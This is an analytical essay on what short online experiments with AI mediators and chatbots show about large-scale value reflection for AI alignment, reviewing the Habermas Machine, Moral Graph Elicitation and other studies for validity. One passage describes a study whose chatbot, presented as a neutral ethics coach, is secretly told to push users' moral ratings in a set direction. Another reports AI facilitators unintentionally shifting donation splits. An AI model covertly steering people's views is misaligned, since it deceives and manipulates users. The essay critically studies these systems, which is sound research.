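# What short online experiments in AI-assisted value deliberation can show about large-scale reflection

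## The inference from small experiments to large-scale reflection

AI-assisted value deliberation is discussion of a contested moral or political question in which an AI system interviews people, summarizes their views, or drafts statements that a group might accept. Researchers have run online experiments on it since 2022. They pay participants, put them in small groups or have each one talk to a chatbot, and measure their opinions with survey questions. Sessions usually last an hour or less. The best-known system is probably the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind tested on small groups in Britain. It is an AI mediator, meaning a system that collects participants' views and drafts statements or questions for them. When a study of this kind succeeds, participants' opinions are closer together at the end than at the start.

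From such results, some people conclude that if an hour with an AI mediator can bring strangers closer on a divisive question, a similar procedure, run with more people and for longer, could settle what very powerful AI systems should value.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) express a cautious version of this hope. In their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot interviews people about what matters to them in a given situation and then asks them which of two values is wiser. They tried it on 500 Americans with three prompts, and 89.1% of the participants felt well represented. They suggest that aligning the most powerful models through "something like the moral graph" could help direct AI toward collective human flourishing, but this would extend the method far beyond the 500 people and three prompts they tested.

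The inference depends on several claims. The first is that the procedure changed participants' answers more than an hour's thought or a wish to please the researcher would have. The second is that their values changed, and for good reasons, rather than just their willingness to tick "agree". The third is that the result would hold for vastly more people, who would deliberate for much longer about harder questions and have something to lose. Even if all three are true, someone still has to argue that agreement reached in this way is a good thing to build into a machine, which no experiment on opinion change can establish.

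### Why alignment researchers want a reflection procedure

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the right aims. Klingefjord and colleagues think the obvious choice, whatever the system's operator intends, is not enough. Some operators mean harm, and even those who don't may cause it by competing with one another. For example, a model that faithfully helps a party win votes may, under pressure, produce campaigns so persuasive that they damage everyone's ability to tell what is true.

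People's values change, sometimes for the better, which is a problem for the alternative of asking people what they value and building that into an AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. People today who would choose liberal democratic values are in a better position, but they too might want to revise their definition after further discussion, and would not want to be held to their first version for a million years.

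In a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that most people in most periods have held atrocious beliefs, including support for slavery, and that those beliefs broke down at least partly because of ethical reflection. He presumes that people alive now have similar prejudices. Such errors do the most damage if nobody can correct them later. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses "lock-in", the permanent fixing of certain values or conditions. A sufficiently powerful actor might cause lock-in deliberately, or humanity might drift onto a path that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

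A reflection procedure is any organised way for people to examine and revise their values before those values guide a decision. Part of its appeal is political, since people can agree on a procedure while disagreeing about the answer. The Arbital entry compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other write his figure into an AI, and a compromise figure would satisfy neither, but both might accept a machine that weighs the evidence by the rules of probability. The entry concedes that it is easier to agree on the machine before it has given its answer.

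In his interview, MacAskill also separates three problems: controlling a system (getting it to clean the room without putting the cat in the bin), finding out what a society wants, and working out what is actually right. To show that the last two differ, he imagines asking "what do we want?" a few hundred years ago, when "we" would have meant white men. Convergence in a study is fairly direct evidence of what the participants come to want. For someone who shares MacAskill's view that some moral opinions are simply mistaken, it is weaker evidence of what is right, because the participants' judgments are guesses at the truth, useful as data, and people can converge on a wrong guess.

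### Four proposals

Coherent extrapolated volition is the oldest of the proposals discussed here. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) defines it as what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they hope to be, and had spent longer maturing together. A superintelligence would work out what humanity would want under those conditions and act on the parts where the extrapolated wishes converge and support one another.

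The long reflection is a period in which humanity, after reducing the risk of extinction to near zero, takes time to work out what is of value before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill suggested it might last a million years; the reference entry *Long reflection* lists other estimates, which start at centuries. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which describes humanity as free, once the risk is low, to consider which vision of its future would best realise its potential.

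Amplification, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed, starts with a person who answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to AI assistants. Developers train a new assistant to imitate the person and assistants working together, give the person copies of it, and repeat the process. If nothing goes wrong, the answers eventually draw on far more thinking than any one person could do.

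Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, which would let the judge rule correctly on questions she could not have answered alone.

An hour-long group discussion relates differently to the long reflection, amplification and debate. In the long reflection, real people deliberate, and a short experiment is a tiny and unusual sample of what they would do. Amplification builds long reasoning out of short pieces of human work, so a short session might resemble one of the pieces quite well, and the remaining doubt is about how the pieces fit together. In a debate, the judge has to pick the better-supported answer, which is a different skill from finding common ground with four strangers.

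In coherent extrapolated volition, an AI predicts what people would conclude, without anyone actually deliberating. An experiment can help only by showing which direction people's views move when their knowledge or arguments improve. Yudkowsky uses the term "distance" for how far such a prediction reaches. People would readily accept a short-distance conclusion once somebody explained it. A medium-distance conclusion takes "extended education and argument" before it becomes obvious in retrospect, and a long-distance conclusion is incomprehensible to the person of today. His example is Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and is asked what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Yudkowsky writes that even if Fred absorbed a crash course perfectly, years would pass before he could answer. An hour online can plausibly show people moving a short distance, but most of what the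 advocates of reflection hope for is at a greater distance.

### Five conditions of the experiments

Five features of the existing studies stand between their results and any of these proposals.

- Recruited panels: the participants mostly come from online panels, the pools of people who have registered with a company to take paid studies.
- Small groups: a participant deliberates with a handful of others, or with nobody but a chatbot.
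- Short sessions: an hour leaves little time to learn anything difficult, to sleep on an argument, or to talk it over with friends who disagree.
- Low stakes: participants collect the same fee whatever they conclude, and in most cases nobody acts on the conclusion.
- Questions chosen for tractability: researchers need questions that strangers can grasp in minutes and on which some movement is possible.

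Each of these design choices is sensible for a researcher with a limited budget, but large-scale reflection would lack all of them. Because they occur together, a study that changes only one, for instance by recruiting a better sample, still doesn't show how the others interact. People who compromise easily over a small question for a small fee might not do so when the question is large and their own interests depend on it.

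### The sample effect and the target effect

Internal validity is about whether a study's treatment caused the observed difference among the people who took part. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* explains that researchers have to establish this before extrapolating to anyone else. The finding that 89.1% of people felt well represented does not by itself show a treatment effect, which is the difference between what happens with the procedure and what would have happened without it.

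External validity is how far a finding holds for people, treatments, outcomes and settings other than those in the study. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, give each of these dimensions a letter: X for populations, T for treatments, Y for outcomes and C for contexts. They then write down two quantities. The first is the sample average treatment effect, which an experiment estimates:

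`SATE = E_P { Y_i(T = 1, c) − Y_i(T = 0, c) }`

*P* is the set of units in the experiment, `E_P` is an average over them, and *i* is one unit, usually a person. *T* is the treatment, equal to 1 for units that receive it and 0 for those that do not. The context is *c*, which is Miami in 2015 in one of Egami and Hartman's examples, a door-to-door canvassing experiment. `Y_i(T = 1, c)` is a potential outcome, the result that unit *i* would show if treated in that context, and `Y_i(T = 0, c)` is the result it would show if untreated. Nobody can observe both for the same unit, but random assignment makes the difference between the average treated result and the average untreated result an unbiased estimate of the whole expression.

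Group agreement is the percentage of a group's members who agree with a position minus the percentage who disagree. If four people in a group of five agree and one disagrees, it is 80 minus 20, or 60 points. Suppose groups are randomly assigned to work with or without an AI mediator, and group agreement averages 40 points with the mediator and 28 without it. The estimated sample average treatment effect (SATE) is then 12 points.

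The second quantity is the target population average treatment effect:

`T-PATE = E_P* { Y*_i(T* = 1, c*) − Y*_i(T* = 0, c*) }`

The form is the same, with a star on each element to mark what the researcher wants to know about. *P\** is the target population, *T\** the treatment that somebody would really carry out, *Y\** the outcome that matters and *c\** the context in which this would happen. Much earlier work changed only the population. Egami and Hartman change all four, and their question about external validity is whether the conclusion about the effect's size or sign would still hold after these changes.

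In the invented example, the unit *i* was a group. A group is often the natural unit in deliberation studies because its members influence one another, but this choice causes a problem when the target is humanity as a whole. *P* might contain several hundred groups of five, while *P\** contains one group of eight billion, with no comparable group to serve as a control. A planner can avoid this problem by making the target a very large number of small groups that work in parallel. But then someone has to combine their conclusions, and the method of combining them is a new part of the treatment that an experiment on separate groups does not test.

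### Validity relative to a target

Egami and Hartman write that "no experiment is universally externally valid". External validity is always relative to the targets a researcher states. The canvassing experiment recruited volunteers in Miami-Dade County, and its target population could be adults in Miami, in Florida or in the United States. Its results may generalize well to one of these populations and poorly to another.

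Saying that the AI studies do or don't generalise also means little without specifying what they are being generalised to. A company might want to know how American users would like its chatbot to respond to someone asking for advice about abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues' trial used a representative sample of Americans, included a prompt on abortion, and interviewed participants through a chatbot, which is close to the setting where the company would use the answer. The gaps between the trial and that target are modest. But the same 500 interviews are far, on every dimension, from a settlement of what a superintelligence should do for everybody.

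The table compares the four dimensions of a typical experiment with those of the large-scale reflection that advocates of these proposals have in mind.

| Dimension | A typical experiment | Reflection meant to guide powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Populations (X) | Paid members of online panels, often from a single country | Everyone whom the AI will affect, including people who would never join a panel and perhaps people not yet born |
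| Treatments (T) | Up to an hour with an AI mediator or chatbot, alone or in a small group, on a question that the researchers picked | Years or centuries of learning and argument among very many people, on questions that include some nobody has framed yet |
| Outcomes (Y) | Survey answers, usually straight after the session, such as group agreement or satisfaction | Values that people still endorse after more facts and more arguments, and that are definite enough to direct an AI |
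| Contexts (C) | A research study with little or no effect on anyone's life | A decision with vast and possibly irreversible consequences, which governments and companies have every reason to try to sway |

Each gap requires an assumption, and some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. For populations, Egami and Hartman require that, among people with the same measured characteristics, being in the study is unrelated to how strongly the treatment works. Researchers can adjust for age or education, but not for traits they never measured. A willingness to hear out strangers, for example, might make a person both more likely to join a panel and easier to persuade. For treatments, the assumption is that the differences between the tested version and the real one do not matter. Egami and Hartman again use the canvassing study as an example, since a larger programme might not find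 equally well-established partner organisations or equally good canvassers. An AI mediator is easier to copy than a good canvasser, but copying it does not remove the difference between an hour of deliberation and a year of it.

Few researchers in any field test such assumptions formally. Egami and Hartman reviewed the *American Political Science Review* for 2015 to 2019 and found that only 11% of the experimental studies included a formal analysis of external validity in the main text. None of the papers discussed the conditions under which generalization would be credible. Work on AI-assisted deliberation that omits this analysis is therefore no worse than work in neighbouring fields, but the omission matters more if the results are used to settle questions about the long-run future, which political scientists do not usually propose to do with theirs.

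### Whether the measures capture reflection

The five conditions cover populations, treatments and contexts, but none is directly about outcomes. The gap in outcomes may be the hardest to close because it raises a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measure or treatment captures what it is named after. External validity concerns where else a correctly labelled effect holds. If the label is wrong, a larger and more diverse sample will only make the estimate of the mislabelled effect more precise.

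Arbital lists three directions in which extrapolation improves on a person's present views: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-understanding. Group agreement, the outcome in these experiments, measures none of them. Arbital's warning that "not every change is an improvement" applies here, since a group might agree because its members learned something, because the AI mediator found a sentence vague enough for everybody, or because the one dissenter got tired.

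Agreement also differs from what Yudkowsky means by coherence, which is not a simple majority vote and depends on how strong and how settled people's wishes are. He says that a muddled, minor preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. If the remaining 30% have no view, group agreement is plus 50 points for the position that may well lose on Yudkowsky's account. To narrow this gap, experimenters could easily add questions about how strongly people hold their views and whether those views contradict one another.

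"Deliberation" suggests that people exchange reasons and answer them, but in some designs the participants never address one another and only rate what an AI system has written. Rating AI-written text may be a good procedure, perhaps a better one, but findings about it do not necessarily apply to deliberation in the older sense.

### The size of an effect and its direction

Researchers can try to generalize the size of an effect from a study to a target, or only its direction. In effect-generalization, they might use a 12-point effect in the study to estimate how many points the effect would be in the target. In sign-generalization, they infer only that if the procedure brings people together in the study, it would also do so in the target. Egami and Hartman treat sign-generalization as sometimes a practical compromise when the stronger assumptions behind effect-generalization can't be justified.

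Their method for it uses what they call purposive variations. A researcher deliberately includes different populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts, then tests how many of the variations show an effect with the expected sign. This suits AI-assisted deliberation well, since software makes it easy to run the same session in another country, with another question, or for twice as long. But the variations have to move toward the conditions of large-scale reflection. Twenty variations that last under an hour and leave participants with nothing to lose can provide strong evidence about short, inconsequential sessions, but the sign could still reverse when a participant's own livelihood or religion is at issue.

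Effect-generalization to large-scale reflection looks hopeless for now, because nobody has a sensible way to turn 12 points among groups of five into a number for humanity over a century. Sign-generalization is the realistic aim, but it would show only that people tend to move closer together, not how close they would end up or on what. How useful that is depends on what the AI is supposed to do with the answer. Yudkowsky's scheme requires a good deal of consensus before an AI steers humanity into a narrow future, and much less before it rules one out. A modest tendency to converge, if it proved robust, might therefore help support a shared list of outcomes to avoid, but it would do very little to support a positive plan.

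## Controlled experiments with AI mediators

People might change their answers just because they spent an hour thinking or wanted to please. To show that an AI mediator caused the change, researchers need a comparison group that had the same experience without the AI. Some of the experiments below come much closer to this than others, and how close they come affects what we can conclude from them more than the size of the reported effect does.

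### How the Habermas Machine works

The largest of these experiments appeared in the journal *Science* in 2024. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine on 5,734 residents of the United Kingdom. They designed it as a "caucus mediator", which deals with each party privately and then proposes a text that all of them might accept. The members of a group therefore never talk to one another. In the main version, groups of about five worked through three questions in roughly an hour:

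1. Each participant rates their position on the three questions, on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".
2. For the first question, everyone has five minutes to write a private paragraph giving their opinion, usually with a reason. The average paragraph is 65 words long.
3. The machine turns these paragraphs into several draft group statements. Participants rate how strongly they agree with each draft and how good its argument is, and then rank the drafts.
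4. The top-ranked draft goes back to the group, and each member privately writes a critique of it.
5. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements. Participants rate and rank these too, and say whether they prefer the winning revision or the original winner.
6. The group repeats steps 2 to 5 for the other two questions. Then everyone rates their position on all three questions again.

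Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

The machine selects each statement through a simulated election. A version of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, writes sixteen candidate statements. A smaller model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank the sixteen. The Schulze method, a voting rule that stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, then combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, identify this election as the part of the system most responsible for statements that groups endorsed.

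The system therefore selects statements by predicted approval. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot check facts, and that if participants' opinions are ill-informed, the group statement may be too. This limitation is tolerable for their purpose, which was to find common ground. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes mediation will make a group wiser as well as bring it closer together.

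Each result also rests on far fewer people than the total of 5,734. That total evidently includes 2,473 people whose responses trained the system, and the researchers divided the remaining participants among seven experiments. The main results on opinion change come from three cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups.

### The machine against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine's task was difficult by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly making one member of each group the mediator. These human mediators were ordinary participants with some training, and they earned a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. In each round, the other members read one statement by the human and one by the machine. They preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time.

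The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and participants tended to rate longer statements more highly. But even after the researchers adjusted for length, participants agreed more strongly with the machine's statements. Another 155 raters, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. According to the main text, these raters saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summed up the group's opinions, or in whether they included the minority's view. The article's summary page nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities they scored higher. This may refer to another item, on which raters thought the machine's statements less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

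A margin of 56 to 44 over amateurs is respectable but not large, and a professional mediator might do better than they did. The preference is also a judgement about two texts, so someone can prefer the machine's statement without changing their own view.

In all three main cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two times in three, but that could have been because the revision came later and had taken them more work. To test whether the critiques themselves made a difference, the researchers ran a further experiment in which 245 people in 50 groups wrote critiques, then ranked statements from a machine that had received the critiques and from one that had not. They ranked the statements written with the critiques higher. Since the same people judged both kinds at the same time, this is good evidence that the machine used their objections.

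### How much opinions converged

Group agreement rose by 8.6 points in the first cohort, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third, an average of about eight. In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and the other two cohorts showed similar shifts.

An average rise of eight points is smaller than it may sound. In a group of five, one person who switches from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so the average would rise by eight if one person switched in one of every five discussions and nobody else moved. A neutral member who joins the larger side adds 20 points, so part of the increase could come from undecided people picking a side rather than from opponents reconciling.

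For comparison, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who wrote their opinions and then rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Group agreement fell by half a point, which was not a statistically significant change, but the difference from the main cohorts was significant (P = 0.006). This is fairly convincing evidence that an hour of writing opinions and reading other people's does not by itself bring a group closer to agreement.

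The comparison with unmediated groups is weaker evidence about the AI. The researchers recruited the comparison participants separately instead of using random assignment, so there is less assurance that the two sets of participants were alike. The comparison groups wrote no critiques and never had a shared text to approve or reject. They also had no conversation in which to ask questions or reply to objections, although the article's summary page describes them as people who "directly exchanged views, unmediated". None of the seven experiments compares the machine with an ordinary discussion of the same length.

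One exploratory result suggests that the AI may not have caused the convergence of opinion. In the experiment with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues found that opinions converged in much the same way in rounds where the group preferred the human's statement. They suggest that the cause may be caucus mediation itself, whether the mediator is a human or an AI. People may change their views because they read a shared text drafted by a mediator who has heard everyone out. I find this reading of the design plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Participants in those rounds had also read a statement by the machine. The rounds that the human won are also not a random selection, since they may have been the ones where the group was easy to reconcile.

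Participants said that their view had not changed after 60.3% of rounds, and that it had moved closer to the group's after 30.1%. Yet after 66.6% of rounds they chose the final group statement, over their own original paragraph, as the best expression of what they now thought. The 60.3% and the 66.6% must overlap, so in at least a quarter of rounds participants reported no change in their view and still preferred the group's wording to their own.

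Tessler and colleagues also found that the more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected the others' initial views. They infer that a good statement of common ground allows people to shift. The causation could also run the other way, since someone already moving toward the group's view will probably like its statement.

Opinion drifted toward the initial majority more often than toward the initial minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. This happened even though the revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. When the researchers placed each text on a scale between "agree" and "disagree", minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts, which matched their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised drafts.

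People could move toward the majority because it tends to have good arguments or because they conform. The researchers also tested a simpler explanation, that people follow whichever side they see most often. They found no relationship between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far it moved toward the majority. This is evidence against an effect of repetition alone, but it doesn't rule out conformity, because a participant can get a fair idea of what the others think from a single group statement.

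### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of these participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform. To test whether the results would hold in a more nationally representative sample, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people for citizens' assemblies by stratified lottery. The foundation recruited 200 people, who met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and followed the same procedure as the main cohorts. Group agreement again rose significantly, and participants endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the main cohorts had.

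A citizens' assembly normally begins with a phase in which members learn about the subject and hear from experts. The virtual assembly left this out, so its members had only their own knowledge and whatever information from other people's paragraphs appeared in the group statements. Although the assembly lasted three weeks, each session covered three new questions, so nobody returned to a question after a week of thinking about it.

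The assembly had no comparison group of its own, but every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. In exploratory analyses, they found some evidence of this on five of the nine. This is more interesting to advocates of reflection than convergence within a group, because groups that never meet can't be conforming to one another. However, the AI mediator they all used could have moved them in the same direction. The researchers found no statistically significant link between mediator statements that leaned toward one side and groups that moved to that side (P = 0.15). With so few groups, this makes a strong influence less likely but does little to rule out a mild one.

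These results all come from a mediator built on a model that is now several generations old. A newer model might do better, though perhaps not automatically. Tessler and colleagues compared their system with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent model that they had prompted but not specially trained, and found some evidence that the older, specially trained model mediated better.

### Moral Graph Elicitation

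The Habermas Machine asks people where they stand on a policy. In the trial with 500 Americans introduced in the previous section, Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to identify the values behind such positions. They define a value as a criterion that a person uses in making choices and that matters for its own sake. When you choose a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you want it to be open and to be a place where the two of you can talk intimately. Only the second criterion reflects something you care about for its own sake.

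Each participant picked one of three situations in which somebody asks a chatbot for help: a Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, or a user wants to know what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how a chatbot should respond. If the participant began with a slogan, the interviewing chatbot asked what they would pay attention to in such a choice, or about a time they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it.

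The chatbot used each participant's answers to write a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. A card called "Honest Exchange", for example, lists precise phrasing, details that do justice to the topic, and chances to admit the limits of one's own knowledge. Participants could edit their card until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with one, including people who had opened with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

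GPT-4 then wrote short stories for the "wiser than" votes, each about a fictional person who used to live by one participant's value and now lives by another's. Each participant read three stories and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the person had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow, or edge, from the first value to the second for that type of situation. The finished moral graph had 85 distinct values and 100 edges. The median participant took 15 minutes to complete the whole process.

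The researchers then showed participants where their own value had been placed, next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% judged the placement fair. Participants also reported benefits from the process: 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. These answers are encouraging for a procedure that includes abortion among its topics.

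It is hard to find a good comparison for these ratings. Klingefjord and colleagues ran two further exercises, with samples of the same kind, on Pol.is, a platform where people write short comments and vote on each other's. Participants in Moral Graph Elicitation gave higher ratings on every relevant survey question. But the comparison was not randomized, and the separate samples took part in exercises that differed in almost everything, including whether an attentive chatbot spent several minutes asking people about themselves. A more useful control for the 89% fairness figure would put some participants' values in a random place on the graph and ask them whether that was fair, and quite possibly many would say yes.

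The stories raise a similar problem, because the researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A participant who votes yes may be responding to the values or to the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. One check would be to show half of the voters a story in which the same change of values runs in the opposite direction. If they also approved of that change, the edge would mean very little.

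The researchers also see the graph's coherence as a good sign, because they found only one small cycle in it (in a cycle, A is wiser than B, B than C, and C than A). However, 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs, and a graph with 100 edges leaves nearly all of them uncompared, so there was little room for cycles to appear.

In another test, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mixture of cards, some written for the participants' own situation and some for the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose cards from their own situation 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalize to new situations. But the result would be the same if the cards were agreeable enough to suit almost any situation, which is roughly their complaint about rival methods.

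The trial shows that ordinary people can quickly produce values cards they are happy with. It was not designed to detect whether the process changed what anyone valued. For the question of reflection, the main gap is that nobody measured participants' values before and after.

### AI-guided self-reflection

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, ran a randomized experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Their AI talks to each person alone, and the group then meets without it.

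Participants read a short factual introduction to one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. After they had given their initial position on a seven-point scale, they spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

- In the AI arm, they talked to a chatbot that helped them put their view into words, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Its instructions forbade it to persuade them, or to praise or criticise their position.
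- In the static arm, they wrote answers to the same three questions by themselves.
- In the control arm, they watched a YouTube video on an unrelated subject.

Participants then answered a survey, joined two others from the same arm for a ten-minute text chat about the policy, and answered a final survey. Where possible, the researchers put at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy in each group. Sessions averaged 30 minutes.

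Not all researchers have chosen to make the chatbot neutral. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the chatbot's instructions describe it as a neutral ethics coach but also tell it to push people's moral ratings in a set direction without saying so. Both studies use short conversations with an AI about a moral or political question, but pooling their results would be a mistake.

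Li and colleagues' main outcome was the quality of the group's discussion, which they scored with the Discourse Quality Index. Political scientists developed this coding scheme for parliamentary debates, and its criteria include justifying claims, respecting counterarguments and trying to build consensus. Groups in the AI arm scored higher than control groups (d = 0.31). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, so about 62% of the AI groups scored above the median control group. The AI arm also scored higher than the static arm (d = 0.27), while the static arm did no better than the video. The benefit came from groups with real disagreement, where d was 0.38. In groups whose members started on the same side, scores were similar across the three arms.

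The same language model ran the reflection chats and did the scoring, which is an important limitation. People may pick up some of a chatbot's phrasing after seven minutes with it, and a model may give higher scores to prose that resembles its own. Li and colleagues compared the scores with those of a second model and with human judgements on 108 messages, and report good agreement. This reduces the concern, but a better check would be for human coders to score whole discussions without knowing which arm they came from.

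From the first survey to the last, participants' opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points on the seven-point scale in the AI arm, 0.76 in the static arm and 0.79 in the control arm. The differences between the arms were not statistically significant. The chatbot changed the timing, with people in the AI arm moving more during the seven minutes of reflection and less during the group chat. The direction of change didn't differ between the arms, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people.

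Some of that movement is probably noise. In the control arm, 17.4% of participants changed their answer between the first and second surveys after only watching an irrelevant video. The average change was 0.24 points. Because the researchers counted movement in either direction, random variation in how people use a seven-point scale adds to the total. A study without a control group could easily mistake this noise for reflection.

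Opinions also converged in all three arms. During the group chat, the distance between the most extreme members of a group shrank by 0.37 points in the control arm, 0.45 in the static arm and 0.56 in the AI arm. Li and colleagues suggest that reflection with the AI may prepare people to build deeper consensus, but their p-values compare each reduction with zero rather than comparing the arms. They also measured convergence only from the second survey onward, after much of the opinion change in the AI arm had already happened.

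The control groups had no mediator or reflection exercise, but they still came closer together (0.37) after typing to each other for ten minutes. In the Habermas Machine study, the British groups that only rated each other's opinions did not. The two studies used different measures and questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an ordinary conversation might have produced some of the convergence that the Habermas Machine did.

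### A facilitator in the live chat

In a fourth experiment, the AI joins the conversation. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put 879 people into groups of three and had each group divide a donation budget among charities in three rounds, with three different charities each round. In every round, the members proposed a split individually, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then proposed a split again. The researchers donated $7,200, split according to the results.

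The larger of their two studies, with 675 people in 225 groups, has the cleanest comparison of any described here. Every group did three rounds in random order: one with an AI facilitator that summarized the discussion, one with an AI facilitator that looked for specific problems (such as agreement without reasons) and intervened, and one with no facilitator. In the unassisted round, therefore, the same people did the same kind of task for the same length of time, with only the AI removed.

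The facilitators did not significantly increase consensus. The estimates were all slightly positive, and the researchers had recruited enough groups to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect. But there was little room for improvement, because the median consensus score after the first round's discussion was already 91 out of 100. How to divide money among good causes is probably easy to agree on, and the groups also had an incentive to agree, because those with more consensus had more say over the final donations. So the result doesn't show that facilitators would fail on a question like abortion. But it fits the finding from the control arm of Li and colleagues that people who can talk to each other often get most of the way to consensus without help.

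Participants liked the AI facilitators, and many said the AI had made sure everyone was heard, even though messages were no more evenly distributed among participants with the AI than without it. This is worrying for anyone who relies on satisfaction ratings, such as the 89% in Moral Graph Elicitation, because people's sense of being included, even when sincere, may be poor evidence of what the process did.

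Parisi and colleagues also found that the facilitators changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the more interventionist facilitator than they did unassisted, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. Nobody had instructed the facilitators to do this. Based on the transcripts, the researchers think the AI tended to restate members' proposals, including unusual ones, and that the repetition gave these more weight. The analysis was exploratory, but it gives an example of how a mediator can alter a group's conclusion while the consensus score stays flat. It also makes the non-significant bias check in the virtual citizens' assembly less reassuring.

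Other recent experiments include *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), which randomly assigned 200 adults either to talk to one of three chatbots or to read a fixed AI-written text. This design separates the effect of conversation from that of the content.

The table compares the four main experiments, with the citizens' assembly on its own row. The delay varies slightly for the Habermas Machine because participants re-rated their positions only after finishing all three questions.

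| Experiment | Sample | Group size | Minutes per question | Main outcome | Delay before measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine, main cohorts (Tessler and colleagues) | 1,692 UK residents from a crowdsourcing platform | About 5 | About 15 | Group agreement up by about 8 points | None beyond the same one-hour session |
| Virtual citizens' assembly (Tessler and colleagues) | 200 UK residents chosen by stratified lottery | About 5 | About 15 | Group agreement up by a similar amount | None beyond the same one-hour session |
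| Moral Graph Elicitation (Klingefjord and colleagues) | 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics | 1, with a chatbot | 15 (median, whole process) | 89% judged their value's place fair | Survey after taking part |
| AI-guided self-reflection (Li and colleagues) | 1,173 Americans from an online panel | 1 with a chatbot, then 3 | 17 (7 of reflection, 10 of group chat) | Discourse quality up by d = 0.31; total opinion change alike in all arms | None |
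| Live facilitation (Parisi and colleagues) | 879 English speakers from an online panel | 3 | 5 of discussion in a 15-minute round | No significant gain in consensus; allocations shifted by up to 5.5 points | None |

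## Comparisons of online panels with wider populations

Nearly all the participants in these experiments came from online panels, whose members differ from the public in obvious ways. The results could still hold for other people, because two populations can start with different opinions and change by the same amount.

### When a panel gives the same effect as the public

The condition from the first section is that, among people with the same measured traits, taking part is unrelated to how strongly they respond. To write it in symbols, let `S_i` be 1 if person *i* takes part and 0 if not, and let `X_i` stand for traits measured before the treatment:

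`Y_i(T = 1, c) − Y_i(T = 0, c) ⊥ S_i | X_i`

The left side is the treatment's effect on person *i*. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same measured traits". If those traits are age, sex and education, then 40-year-old women with degrees who joined the panel must respond to the treatment like those who would never join one, and the same must be true of every other combination of traits.

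If the condition holds, researchers can correct for an unbalanced sample. They estimate the effect within each category of person and then average the estimates, using the public's proportions instead of the sample's:

`Σ_x Pr*(X = x) · E{ Y_i(T = 1, c) − Y_i(T = 0, c) | X_i = x, S_i = 1 }`

Here `Pr*(X = x)` is the share of the target population in category *x*, and the second factor is the average effect among participants in that category. If people over 65 make up 20% of the public and 5% of the sample, each participant over 65 counts four times. The sum can be calculated only if every category has at least one participant.

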